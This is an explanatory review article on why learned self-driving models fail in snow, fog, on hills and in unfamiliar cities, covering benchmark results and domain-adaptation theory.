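Fog hides the road at a distance, whereas snow can hide the markings directly in front of the car. Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues simulated German country roads in summer and under three depths of snow in *SnowyLane* (2025). In summer, a standard lane detector placed 92 per cent of lane points within five pixels of the correct position. On fully covered roads, a baseline version apparently trained only on summer images scored 4 per cent. After training on snowy images, the detector reached 75 to 85 per cent.

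The markings were invisible in those images, so the detector must have learned to infer the lane from its surroundings. But its estimates were rough. When Gamerdinger and colleagues required lane positions to be accurate to within 10 centimetres on the road itself, the detector scored 94 per cent in summer and at most 28 per cent on snow-covered roads, even after training on snow.

They did better by looking for roadside posts. German standards put these posts half a metre outside the edge marking, so software can fit a curve through them and calculate where the lane must be. By the same 10-centimetre measure, this method scored 73 to 74 per cent on covered roads with two of the three camera-based post detectors they tried, and 45 per cent with the third. Because the method relies on a local convention, a system that learned it in Germany could place the lane wrongly in a country with different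 posts, and the method would not work on a road without posts.

Snowbanks can provide a similar cue. *UAV-based Intelligent Information Systems on Winter Road Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes lidar scans of the same roads in October and January. By January, snow partly or completely covered the markings, but the banks at the sides still allowed an estimate of the road's width. The width between the banks may not match the painted lanes. If other drivers have formed two lanes where the markings show three, a car that follows the hidden markings will be in the wrong place.

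Human drivers also change their behaviour, leaving longer gaps on ice and following the tracks of the car in front. A model trained on dry-road traffic may therefore predict wrongly how soon a car will stop or pull out, even if it detects every car. Snow can also cover traffic signs, so the software has to rely on a map or on what other drivers do.

According to *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026), falling snow disrupts lidar by producing false returns, blocking the view of objects and weakening the pulse. Simulations usually include flakes in the air but leave out the snow that settles on cars and changes their shape. An earlier study found that vehicle detection dropped by up to 50 per cent in heavy snow, but it pooled datasets recorded with different lidars, so some of the drop may come from differences in equipment. Slush and road salt also stick to sensors, and a blob on a lens can hide the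 same part of the view until it is removed.

Loss of grip is the most dangerous change, and it is often invisible, as with black ice. A car can measure grip directly by braking or turning hard enough for its tyres to begin to slip, but only on the patch of road it is already on. Ben Bauchwitz, a scientist at the research company Charles River Analytics, told Smart Cities Dive in 2025 that Waymo needed to learn the physics of how a car responds "in different kinds of snow".

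### Why hills confuse a camera

A single camera image doesn't directly measure distance. Many lane detectors have therefore assumed that the road is flat, which lets them convert each point in the image into a position on the ground. *HSDF-Lane* (Boo, Joung et al., 2026) explains that this assumption distorts the lanes wherever the road isn't flat.

Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, and the road rises by 1 metre over the next 40. A lane marking at that point is only half a metre below the camera, so it appears very close to the horizon, and a system that assumes the road is flat would place it 120 metres away. The system would also triple the marking's sideways position, from 1.8 metres to 5.4, so the lane would appear to widen with distance. If the road instead drops by 1 metre, the marking seems to be 24 metres away and the lane appears to narrow.

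This error occurs mostly where the slope changes, at the foot of a hill or near its top. A long, even slope causes little of it, because the car tilts with the road and the surface ahead is flat relative to the camera.

Newer models estimate the height of the road as well as the lanes. *SC-Lane* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2025) does this by testing several possible slopes at each point and learning which to rely on. It also requires successive estimates to agree, since the road stays still while the car moves. Boo and colleagues sample many heights at each point instead of a few fixed slopes.

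The table compares F1 scores, in per cent, over several years on OpenLane, a benchmark built from 1,000 scenes recorded by Waymo cars. OpenLane counts a lane as correct if at least 75 per cent of its points are within 1.5 metres of their true positions, and it reports "up and down" scenes separately. The first row comes from *ReManNet* (2026) and the others from Boo and colleagues.

| Model | All scenes | Up and down | Gap |
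|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-LaneNet (2019) | 44.1 | 40.8 | 3.3 |
| LATR (2023) | 61.9 | 55.2 | 6.7 |
| SC-Lane (2025) | 64.3 | 54.6 | 9.7 |
| HSDF-Lane (2026) | 66.3 | 58.9 | 7.4 |
| HSDF-Lane, larger version (2026) | 66.9 | 58.2 | 8.7 |

Lane detection on hills has improved a lot since 2019, but it has improved more in other conditions, widening the gap. The larger version of HSDF-Lane has the best overall score but does slightly worse on hills than the smaller version, so a better average doesn't guarantee progress in less common conditions. Hills aren't unusually hard by this measure, though, since the smaller version scored 57.4 at night and 58.3 at intersections.

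These models had hilly scenes in their training data, so the scores don't show how a detector trained in a flat city would perform on hills. Some limits also come from a model's design. Boo and colleagues' model searches for the road only within 5 degrees above or below the plane of the car, roughly a 9 per cent change in slope. If a street steepens by more than that, the road surface may lie outside the search range.

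Near the top of a hill, the camera may have no view of the road ahead. If a level street suddenly tips into a 10 per cent descent, a camera 1.5 metres above the road has no view of the surface beyond the brow until the car is 15 metres from it, or about one second away at 50 km/h. A taller vehicle beyond the brow may be visible earlier, but a fallen cyclist may not. The hill also blocks lidar and radar. A map can supply the shape of the road, but not what is lying on it.

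### Downhill on snow

Gravity affects braking in a way that makes snow and hills much worse together. On a slope of angle θ, the tyres can slow the car by at most μg cos θ, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Going downhill, gravity pulls the car forward by g sin θ. The shortest stopping distance from speed v is therefore

d = v² / (2g(μ cos θ − sin θ)).

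The table applies this at 50 km/h. The friction values are typical examples, and the distances cover only the braking itself. Each second taken to detect a hazard and start braking adds another 14 metres.

| Surface | Level road | Down a 10 per cent grade |
|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt, μ = 0.8 | 12 m | 14 m |
| Snow, μ = 0.2 | 49 m | 99 m |
| Ice, μ = 0.1 | 98 m | The car does not stop |

The hill adds about 2 metres to the stopping distance on dry asphalt and 50 metres on snow. The slope reduces braking by the same amount on both surfaces, but snow provides much less braking to begin with. On a 10 per cent downhill grade, gravity cancels half of the available grip when the friction coefficient (μ) is 0.2 and all of it when μ is 0.1.

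A controller that has learned to drive in snow and on hills separately can still misjudge a snowy hill. Suppose it has trained on many dry hills and a lot of level snow, but very few snowy hills. It could learn from the hills that a descent lengthens braking distance by about 15 per cent, and from the snow that braking takes four times as far. Combining the two gives an estimate of about 56 metres for a snowy descent, but the real distance is 99 metres, so a controller that relied on the estimate would still be moving fast when it reached the obstacle.

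Small errors in estimating grip also matter more on the slope. If the controller estimates μ as 0.25 when it is really 0.20, it underestimates the stopping distance by 10 metres on level ground and by 33 metres on the descent.

A planner that uses the formula doesn't need examples of every combination. This is an advantage of building known physics into a system instead of learning everything from recordings. The planner still needs good estimates of the gradient and the grip, though the gradient is easy to get from a map or a tilt sensor. It also has to slow the car before a hazard is visible, to about 35 km/h if the car is to stop within 49 metres on the snowy descent.

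### Cameras alone, or several sensors?

People drive through snow and fog by sight, but careful drivers also notice how far ahead they can see and slow down to match. Elon Musk defends Tesla's reliance on cameras alone by calling its cameras and AI the "digital equivalent of eyes and a brain", according to Smart Cities Dive. That comparison holds only if the software can also assess how far its cameras can see, and US investigators doubt that Tesla's could in the low-visibility crashes.

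Another argument for cameras is that several sensors may give conflicting readings. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera shows an empty road, the software must choose which reading to use, and either choice can be dangerous. Bijelic and colleagues' results support this concern, since simply combining sensors worked worse in dense fog than using the camera alone. However, their adaptive design did better than both. Conflicting readings are therefore a reason to combine sensors carefully rather than a strong reason to leave some out.

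Eran Ofir, who runs the driving-software company Imagry, added that comparing sensors takes time. He told Smart Cities Dive that Imagry's system, which works without detailed maps, responds in less than 100 milliseconds. At 50 km/h a car travels 1.4 metres in that time. A delay of a few hundred milliseconds would matter in a near miss, but the distance travelled is small compared with the 50 metres that a snowy hill can add to braking. Ofir also expects cars that depend on maps to struggle in winter storms, while Tesla's system can take cues from its surroundings. That is plausible where snowbanks have moved the usable lane, but a map can show where the markings are under the snow and how steep the road is beyond the top of a hill.

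Cost is probably the best argument for cameras, because cheaper cars sell in larger numbers and a larger fleet records more rare weather. In *FogDrive*, training on foggy images recovered most of the camera's lost performance, as supporters of this strategy would predict. But the simulator knew where every vehicle was, so it could label even those that were almost invisible. A camera-only fleet has to work out the labels from its own images. It can sometimes use later frames, when the other vehicle is closer, but it can't label a vehicle that never emerges from the fog. Cars with radar could provide some of the missing labels.

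Guo and colleagues also object to lidar and radar because both send out signals, which may interfere with one another as more vehicles carry these sensors. Thermal cameras avoid this problem because they only receive the heat that objects give off, but they would still add to the cost of each car.

The argument for using several sensors is that they fail in different conditions. Bauchwitz described the benefit as having "at least one sensor stream that can penetrate any kind of weather". The measurements support this for detecting cars, particularly in fog and heavy snow. The support is much weaker for pedestrians and cyclists, because radar, which penetrates bad weather best, barely detects them. Panwar and colleagues found only a small gain from adding radar to camera and lidar, from 0.655 to 0.663 in dense fog. Their simulated radar faced forwards, covered fewer than half of the labelled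 vehicles and didn't record the strength of each echo, so a better one might add more.

The evidence favours using several sensors in fog, provided that the software learns when each one is unreliable. There is much less evidence that they help in snow or on hills. Neither lidar nor radar can detect what is beyond the crest of a hill, and none of these experiments tested whether extra sensors improve a car's estimate of grip. Waymo's cars had cameras, lidar and radar in 2025, when David Margines, one of the company's product directors, said that it had "not yet validated" its system for driverless operation in snow.

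## How much do learned drivers lose when the scene or the city changes?

A detector that misses half the cars in fog won't necessarily cause twice as many crashes, because the car may slow down or detect the other vehicle a moment later. To find out how much worse a controller drives, researchers have to let it drive in both familiar and changed conditions. They have done this most carefully for changes in objects and road layout. There is less evidence about weather, and most of the evidence about new cities comes from open-loop tests.

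### The same road with one thing changed

Many researchers test driving models in CARLA, a free simulator that generates camera and lidar data for virtual towns. The usual CARLA benchmarks reuse the kinds of scenario the models trained on, so a high score may partly reflect memorisation. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) was designed to avoid this, using 100 pairs of short routes that average 219 metres. The first route in each pair uses standard CARLA content. The second keeps the same road, starting point and background traffic but makes one deliberate change, such as having a deer cross the road instead of a pedestrian. If a model completes the first route but fails the second, the change is the likely cause.

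The 17 new classes of scenario change the objects, their layout or how the car must behave, but not the weather.

Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned models through the routes three times. The table gives the percentage of runs completed without a collision or traffic violation. The last row is for a rule-based driver that receives full information from the simulator.

| Model | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative loss |
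|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.8% |

The learned models lost 22.8 per cent of their success rate on average. The expert lost less than 2 per cent, so the changed routes were solvable. The researchers had extended the expert's hand-written rules to cover the new scenarios, so its smaller loss doesn't mean that such rules generalise better.

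PlanT 2.0 had the highest success rate of the learned models on familiar routes and the largest relative drop on changed ones. It gets the exact position of every object from the simulator instead of using cameras or lidar, so its failures come from planning rather than poor perception.

### Which changes did the damage?

Gerstenecker and colleagues looked more closely at the four models that did well on familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. They combined each model's success rate with a driving score, which gives partial credit for unfinished routes and subtracts for infractions, by taking the harmonic mean of the two, 2ab/(a + b). This combined score stays low if either one is low.

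| What the changed route requires | Example | Average loss in combined score |
|---|---|---|
| New behaviour | Waiting at a fully blocked road | 53.6% |
| Steering round something unfamiliar | A car parked at an odd angle | 33.6% |
| Braking for something unfamiliar | An animal crossing the road | 7.2% |
| Ignoring something irrelevant | Roadworks beside the road | About 4% |

The models performed fairly well when an unfamiliar object required a familiar response. Three of the four were unaffected by snow or stickers covering part of a stop sign. The fourth, SimLingo, still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line. Animals with long, human-like legs, such as deer, were more likely to trigger braking than pigs or crocodiles.

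They did much worse when the right response was new. In one class of scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the car should stop and wait 60 seconds for the simulator to remove them. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5 per cent of its combined score in these scenarios. TransFuser++ lost the least, 26.7 per cent, but in one example it detected the vehicle in its way and still planned to drive at full speed. When pedestrians walked along the lane ahead, SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, with collisions in 87 per cent of the runs.

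The most extreme obstacle was a large wall across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. All four models scored around 100 without the wall and 0 with it. SimLingo planned a path along the printed road and identified a car in the picture. But the picture can't fully explain the failures, because the models also failed at the one wall in five that had no road printed on it. TransFuser++ also failed despite having lidar, which measures a flat surface whatever is printed on it.

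The 53.6 per cent loss combines the effect of unfamiliarity with the difficulty of an extra task. For most kinds of change, the familiar route contains a standard version of the same problem, but for the new behaviours it leaves out the difficult part, so the comparison is between an open road and a blocked one. Results for single classes are also rough, because 100 pairs spread over 17 classes leave about six for each.

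### Shortcut learning

Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't the reason for it. In standard CARLA roadworks, for example, traffic cones and a warning sign always appear with the obstacle. A model can learn to change lanes when it detects cones, without learning that it must not drive into an occupied space. Both rules fit the training examples equally well, so imitation learning doesn't favor the better one.

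Gerstenecker and colleagues found such shortcuts by removing one item at a time. Without the cones, PlanT 2.0's score at roadworks fell from 100 to 0, although it still received the exact position of the large warning sign blocking the lane. Removing the sign cut TransFuser++'s score from 33 to 0 but SimLingo's only from 76 to 56, so different models had learned different cues. PlanT 2.0 also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way, apparently because the mailbox stood where a cone usually would.

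More driving data helps with this problem only if it breaks the link between the cue and the right answer. A few recordings of roadworks without cones might remove the shortcut, but a million with cones would not. Snow could break similar links on real roads by covering markings and signs, but *Fail2Drive* doesn't test this.

### Driving in bad weather

In fog, Guo and colleagues' camera-only controller completed 52.4 per cent of drives in CARLA's Town02 and 48.2 per cent in Town03. At night, with glare, it completed 55.1 per cent in Town02 and 50.8 per cent in Town03. Town03 was new to the controller, but the paper describes Town02 as unseen in one place and as the training town in another. It is therefore unclear whether the difference of about four points measures the effect of unfamiliar streets.

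The study gives no result for clear weather, so the effect of the fog alone cannot be calculated. But with a thermal image blended in, the same controller completed 93.8 per cent of its drives in foggy Town03, so most of its failures there without the thermal image probably came from poor visibility and not from the new streets. The controller, CILRS, dates from 2019, and a modern one might do better.

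Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, fitted a Volkswagen Passat with a steering network modelled on NVIDIA's from 2016. They trained the network on 150 drives along one 450-metre street with parked cars and no lane markings, then tested it on the same street in another season. The car made three runs in each condition. It finished all three in normal conditions, which served as the baseline, but one on a wet road and none with raindrops, low sun or mud on the windscreen.

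The car drove at a fixed 20 km/h, so the failures on the wet road probably came from the changed appearance of the surface rather than loss of grip. The researchers then retrained the network on a set that also included copies of the original images with artificial effects such as blur, noise and glare. The new version finished all 15 runs, including those in normal conditions. Retraining therefore recovered much of the loss without any recordings of bad weather, at least for a small network on a familiar street. Three runs per condition are too few to give precise failure rates.

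Lambertenghi and colleagues also applied the alterations live while the original network drove, to check whether errors on recorded images predict failures on the road. The rank correlation between steering error and failure rate was 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect match. None of the five alterations with the largest errors on recordings were among the five that caused the most failures. For instance, artificial raindrops produced large steering errors on recordings, but the car still finished its route with them at full strength. Real raindrops, however, stopped all three runs on a slightly longer route.

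Results with artificial snow depended on the effect used. With one snow effect, the car finished at the highest strength, but with another, which drew separate flakes, it failed at every strength except the lowest. A report that a car passed a snow test therefore means little unless it describes the snow. The road test did not include fog because the software needed 288 milliseconds to add it to each image, far above the limit of 33.

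The same car also ran a lidar system that finds obstacles by grouping nearby laser points, without a learned detector. The car collided at all three strengths of artificial fog added to the lidar data. Replacing a learned component with a hand-written one doesn't solve the problem if the sensor data are too poor.

### Fog and snow on recorded drives

Most weather tests of newer planners are open-loop and use artificial weather. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) added heavy fog and snow to images from nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore. The table omits one of their six planners, which has no comparable clear-weather score. Path error is the average distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds. The collision rate is the percentage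 of planned paths that would hit something in the recording.

| Planner | Path error: clear | Fog | Snow | Collision rate: clear | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 3.28 | 5.77 | 7.69 | 1.61 | 5.38 | 6.58 |
| UniAD | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.18 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| DistillDrive | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 | 0.62 | 1.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

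Snow hurt performance more than fog on almost every measure, but this ranking may not hold on real roads. Both effects come from a general image filter that, unlike real fog, affects near and far objects equally. The snow also doesn't reduce grip, as in any open-loop test.

Snow left CoIRL-AD's average path error almost unchanged, at 0.64 metres, but nearly tripled its collision rate. The average can mislead because it counts a small sideways error the same on an empty road, where it is harmless, as beside a parked truck, where it is dangerous.

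### From Boston to Singapore

Most published nuScenes scores don't measure how well a model performs in a new city. *CityGen* (2026) points out that the standard procedure trains and tests models on scenes from both Boston and Singapore. To measure how much worse a model performs in a new city, researchers have to train it on one city and test it on the other.

*RoCA* (2025) reports tests of two planners across two cities, in both directions. The planners were trained in one city and then planned paths for recordings from the other, first without any training on local data and then after ordinary fine-tuning on it.

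| Planner and direction | Path error: zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Collision rate: zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, Boston to Singapore | 1.245 m | 1.193 m | 0.430% | 0.263% |
| VAD, Singapore to Boston | 1.157 m | 1.105 m | 0.224% | 0.190% |
| SparseDrive, Boston to Singapore | 0.904 m | 0.544 m | 0.174% | 0.114% |
| SparseDrive, Singapore to Boston | 1.014 m | 0.671 m | 0.241% | 0.122% |

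Local data helped in every case, but the size of the benefit varied with the planner and the measure. In Singapore, fine-tuning reduced VAD's path error by 4 per cent and its collision rate by 39 per cent. It reduced SparseDrive's path error by 40 per cent and its collision rate by 34 per cent. The fine-tuned models had also seen more data in total, so part of the gain may come from the extra training rather than from the data being local.

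Fang and colleagues trained SparseDrive only on data from Boston, then tested it there and in Singapore. Its path error was 0.61 metres in Boston and 1.06, 1.08 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore, or roughly twice as large. The collision rate rose from 0.01 per cent in Boston to between 0.10 and 0.51 per cent in Singapore, but the Boston rate is so close to zero that the ratio between the cities means little.

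The Singapore recordings might be harder to drive, which would exaggerate the loss from changing cities. *RoCA* provides some evidence against this, since SparseDrive did slightly better when fine-tuned and tested in Singapore than when fine-tuned and tested in Boston. But the two studies trained and scored the planner differently, and their zero-shot errors for Singapore also differ.

Neither study identifies what caused the loss. Boston drives on the right and Singapore on the left, so the correct path differs at many junctions. The buildings and vegetation differ too. Some of the loss may come from the change in correct path, which a line of code could signal to the model, and the rest from unfamiliar scenery. A move from Boston to Denver would keep traffic on the same side and might reduce performance much less.

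### Distance matters less than layout

Moving a learned driver even a short distance can make it perform worse if the new roads have a different structure. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, trained a planner on four sites and tested it on three others in Aichi Prefecture, Japan. They measured how far each planned path strayed sideways from the direction of the starting lane over eight seconds. With the version adapted to the nearest training site, paths strayed an average of 4.5 metres on a research campus, 4.8 in a suburb and 31.9 in an open park. The park lacked the paired opposite-direction lanes found at all the training sites.

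This measure is flawed because it gives a bad score to a correct turn, which moves the car sideways, and a good score to a planner that barely moves. Li and colleagues found this problem with two methods that adjust a model while it is in use. Both got good scores by producing paths that were nearly stationary or did not depend on the scene.

They also ran closed-loop tests with nuPlan, a dataset and simulator based on real traffic. They fine-tuned the planner on three cities and tested it in another. In each new city, the planner's open-loop score improved but it drove worse in closed loop. Training on more cities can therefore seem to help a planner generalise while making its driving worse. Other methods do improve driving. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that planners adapted from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh substantially outperformed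 unadapted ones.

Even within one city, a planner with a lower path error can complete fewer drives. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recreated 15 Beijing junctions in the CARLA simulator and replayed real traffic through them. VAD had a lower path error than UniAD, 0.89 metres against 1.08, but completed only 35 per cent of its drives, compared with UniAD's 47 per cent. SparseDrive's error doubled in Singapore, which is good evidence that its plans got worse, but we can't calculate from that how many extra crashes to expect.

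### Would a commercial system lose as much?

None of these experiments tested a commercial robotaxi or driver-assistance system. The models are mostly academic and learned from much less driving. The full nuScenes dataset contains about five and a half hours, while NVIDIA's largest training set, described earlier, contains 8,192 hours. A model trained on one small dataset has little chance to learn which features of a street are local, so these experiments may overstate how much performance a large fleet's model would lose in a new city.

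Different sensors could add to the loss. Yu and colleagues trained a vehicle detector on their simulated junctions, where it scored 0.632. It scored 0.129 on real nuScenes images, while the same design trained on nuScenes scored 0.591. They blame the sensor data more than the surroundings for the drop, even though they had matched the simulated sensors to the real ones. They add that similar losses occur between real cars with different equipment. This favours a company like Waymo, which can fit the same sensors to all its new cars, over a supplier whose software has to run on many manufacturers' models.

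Outside evidence about modern systems is weakest on weather. The simulated Beijing junctions include six types of weather, including rain and fog, but Yu and colleagues report results by manoeuvre, not by weather. The closed-loop tests that do report separate results for weather used a 2019 design and a network modelled on one from 2016.

Commercial systems may also have protections that the tested models lack. For example, Waymo's separate safety checks might stop a car at a printed wall. But these checks work only if the software treats the obstacle as a reason to stop, which it did not do in the San Antonio flood.

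## What does learning theory guarantee in rare conditions?

The experiments on new streets and in bad weather measured how much performance particular models lost in particular tests. Statistical learning theory provides more general results, which use a model's errors on past examples to calculate an upper limit on how often it will be wrong in future. The best-known limit applies only to the average over all driving, and only if future driving resembles the training data. Other limits allow for a change in conditions, but they contain terms that nobody can calculate for snow without data from snow.

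### The standard limit on error

Suppose a developer has a fixed list of candidate controllers, scores each decision as right or wrong, and picks the candidate that does best on recorded driving. If the recorded examples are independent and come from the same distribution as future driving, then with probability at least 1 − δ every candidate satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

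True error is the share of decisions the controller would get wrong over all driving from that distribution. Training error is the share it gets wrong in the n recorded examples. |H| is the number of candidates, and ln is the natural logarithm. The developer chooses δ, the accepted risk that the limit fails because the recordings are too unrepresentative.

The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. For one candidate chosen in advance, the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by more than a margin m is at most exp(−2nm²). But the developer chooses after looking at the scores, and any candidate's training error might be low by chance. The probability that at least one of the |H| candidates exceeds the margin is at most the sum of their individual bounds, |H| × exp(−2nm²). Setting this sum equal to δ and solving for m gives the square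 root in the formula.

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 2.2 percentage points. Making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many examples. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) uses a version in which the margin shrinks faster as examples are added, for cases where one of the candidates always matches the human driver. That margin is proportional to ln(|H|/δ)/n, or about 0.1 percentage points here, ignoring a constant factor.

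For neural networks the standard formula is often useless. If each of the 250,000 weights in NVIDIA's 2016 steering network is a 32-bit number, there are 2 to the power of 8 million possible networks, and ln|H| is about 5.5 million. Seventy-two hours of video at ten frames a second contain 2.6 million frames. Even if those frames were independent, the formula would give a margin of 103 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

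The frames also aren't independent, since each one looks much like the one before. Foster and colleagues therefore let n be the number of whole recorded drives. They point out that longer drives don't in general tighten the limit, because the moments within a drive depend on one another.

### An average can hide a dangerous condition

Even a tight limit on true error would apply only to the average across all driving. Like an overall crash rate, that average can hide a high error rate in a rare condition. If the condition makes up a share p of driving, the error rate there can be as high as the overall error rate divided by p. For example, a controller that fails 0.1 per cent of the time overall could fail 10 per cent of the time in a condition that makes up 1 per cent of driving, if it never fails elsewhere.

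The rarer a condition is, the higher the failure rate an overall target allows in it. Snow and ice make up 5 per cent of NVIDIA's largest training set. At that share, the same overall failure rate of 0.1 per cent would allow a 2 per cent failure rate in snow and ice. Snowy rural roads at night might make up about 0.02 per cent, so a controller could fail there every time and still meet the overall target.

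A developer can apply the formula to snow alone, but then only the snowy examples count. If 100 of the 10,000 examples are snowy, the margin grows from 2.2 to 22 percentage points. Frames from the same storm also aren't independent, so a hundred of them are closer to one example than to a hundred. The same shortage of independent examples is one reason it takes so many miles to prove that a car is safe.

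All this still assumes that recorded and future snow come from the same distribution. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, notes that most statistical learning guarantees depend on an unchanged environment. A company that trains its cars in Phoenix and drives them in Fairbanks needs a guarantee that allows for a change in environment.

### When the road differs from the training data

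Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known limit for a model that trains in one setting and works in another. It covers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to brake. For a controller trained on dry roads and used in snow, it becomes

error in snow ≤ error on dry roads + d/2 + λ.

Here d is a distance between the dry and snowy inputs, ranging from 0 to 2. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of dry and snowy errors that any single candidate could achieve.

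The proof compares the trained controller with that best candidate. In snow, the trained controller can be wrong only where the best candidate is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, they disagree in snow at most d/2 more often than on dry roads. On dry roads, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Adding these bounds gives the three terms.

A developer can estimate d without knowing the right action for any image, by training a second model to sort the images into dry and snowy. If a is the share of dry images that this model mislabels and b is the share of snowy ones, d is about 2(1 − a − b). An error rate of 45 per cent on each kind gives d = 0.2, which adds 10 percentage points to the limit, while an error rate of 2 per cent on each gives d = 1.92, which adds 96 points.

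Snow is easy to recognise, so the limit will often be close to 100 per cent even without λ. Strictly, d includes only differences that could make two candidate controllers disagree, so a narrower set of candidates, such as controllers that use only radar, might have a smaller d in snow.

Black ice is the opposite case. Its images look almost the same as those of a wet road, so d is close to zero. But if the right decision differs in 30 per cent of the images, any one controller must be wrong about each of those images either on wet roads or on ice, so λ is at least 0.3. The developer can't discover this from the images alone, because calculating λ requires knowing the right decisions on ice. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also warns that removing the distance between two settings may not be enough.

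*Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) reports that researchers used to assume λ, the joint error, was small and neglect it. Its method estimates λ by using a model's own guesses as the missing labels. If the model mistook ice for a wet road, the estimate would treat that guess as correct. Some newer limits avoid λ, but the replacement described in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) measures how well the correct rule in one setting works in the other, which also requires correct labels for snow.

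A better algorithm can't remove the difficulty. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, considered three assumptions:

- The inputs in the two settings are similar.
- Some candidate does well in both.
- The right answer for a given input is the same in both.

"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" (Ben-David et al., 2010) examines three assumptions about the training and test conditions: the inputs are distributed similarly in both, some classifier available to the learner has low error in both, and any given input has the same label probabilities in both. The paper proves that if either of the first two is missing, the remaining assumptions aren't enough to guarantee success. The result holds for every algorithm that has labelled examples from the training conditions and only unlabelled ones from the test conditions.

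The theorems also affect a popular remedy, reweighting the training data to match the new place. If snow makes up 1 per cent of the training data and 50 per cent of winter driving in a northern town, each snowy example gets a weight of 50 and each dry one a weight of about 0.5. The paper proves that reweighting can greatly improve results on one task and badly damage them on another, even when the two tasks have identical training data. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes a guarantee for reweighting, which requires that the right answer for each input stay the same and that the two sets of inputs not be too far apart. Reweighting for snow also requires at least some snowy examples in the training data.

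Unlabelled recordings can still help. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that in some settings, most of the examples needed can be unlabelled ones from the new place, which a fleet can collect cheaply. They also found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the range of possible inputs grows.

Recordings of people driving in snow are better still, because they contain the driver's actions as well as the images. A developer could train one controller on dry and snowy recordings together, and its errors on new recordings of both would give an upper estimate of λ. But a developer with these recordings could also train for snow directly, and would then need to decide how much weight to give local data.

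### Training for the worst condition

In group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the developer sorts the training data into groups, such as dry roads, rain, fog and snow. Training then aims to minimise the error of the group with the largest error, instead of the average error over all examples. The algorithm does this by giving more weight to groups with larger errors.

Suppose controller A fails in 0.05 per cent of decisions on dry roads and 5 per cent on snow, while controller B fails in 0.2 per cent and 1 per cent. If snow makes up 1 per cent of driving, A averages about 0.10 per cent and B about 0.21 per cent. Ordinary training favours A, and group DRO favours B. B's error is also guaranteed not to exceed 1 per cent in any mixture of dry roads and snow, including in a town with snow for half the year.

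This guarantee holds only for mixtures of the groups that the developer named, and freezing rain on a steep street may not resemble any of them. It also depends on the true error within each group, which is hard to estimate from a few examples. A large network can memorise a few hundred snowy scenes, reducing its training error on snow to zero without driving any better in the next storm. In some groups, every controller does badly. If the camera records nothing in dense fog, training for the worst group can't reduce the error there and may make the controller worse in other conditions.

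### Looking for rules that hold everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to remove shortcuts by finding an internal description of the scene on which the same simple decision rule is best in every training environment. Suppose traffic cones accompany 95 per cent of blocked lanes in one city and 70 per cent in another. The best rule based on cones then differs between the cities, but "don't drive into an occupied space" works equally well in both, so IRM should favour it.

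But if cones mark the obstacle in every environment, as in CARLA's standard roadworks, both rules look invariant. The right response may also differ between environments. A controller restricted to rules that work equally well on wet roads and black ice might have to ignore useful information or drive very slowly on both.

Another objection, from *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023), is that many domain generalization methods add a penalty to the ordinary training error, and reducing the penalty can increase that error. The model may then do worse in both familiar and unfamiliar settings.

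Colored MNIST, a small test built from handwritten digits, shows how hard it is to stop models relying on a shortcut. The digits' colour usually matches the right label in two sets of images, but the match is reversed in a third. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that ordinary training scored 21.1 per cent on the reversed set, IRM 21.5 and group DRO 21.2. The paper's new method reached 59.9 per cent, so the images contained useful information that neither IRM nor group DRO made the models use.

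### Ordinary training is hard to beat

Earlier papers had reported gains from many methods for handling unfamiliar settings, but they used different networks, data and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods under equal conditions. Its test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Each test measured a network's accuracy on one domain after training on the others. The study trained 45,900 networks.

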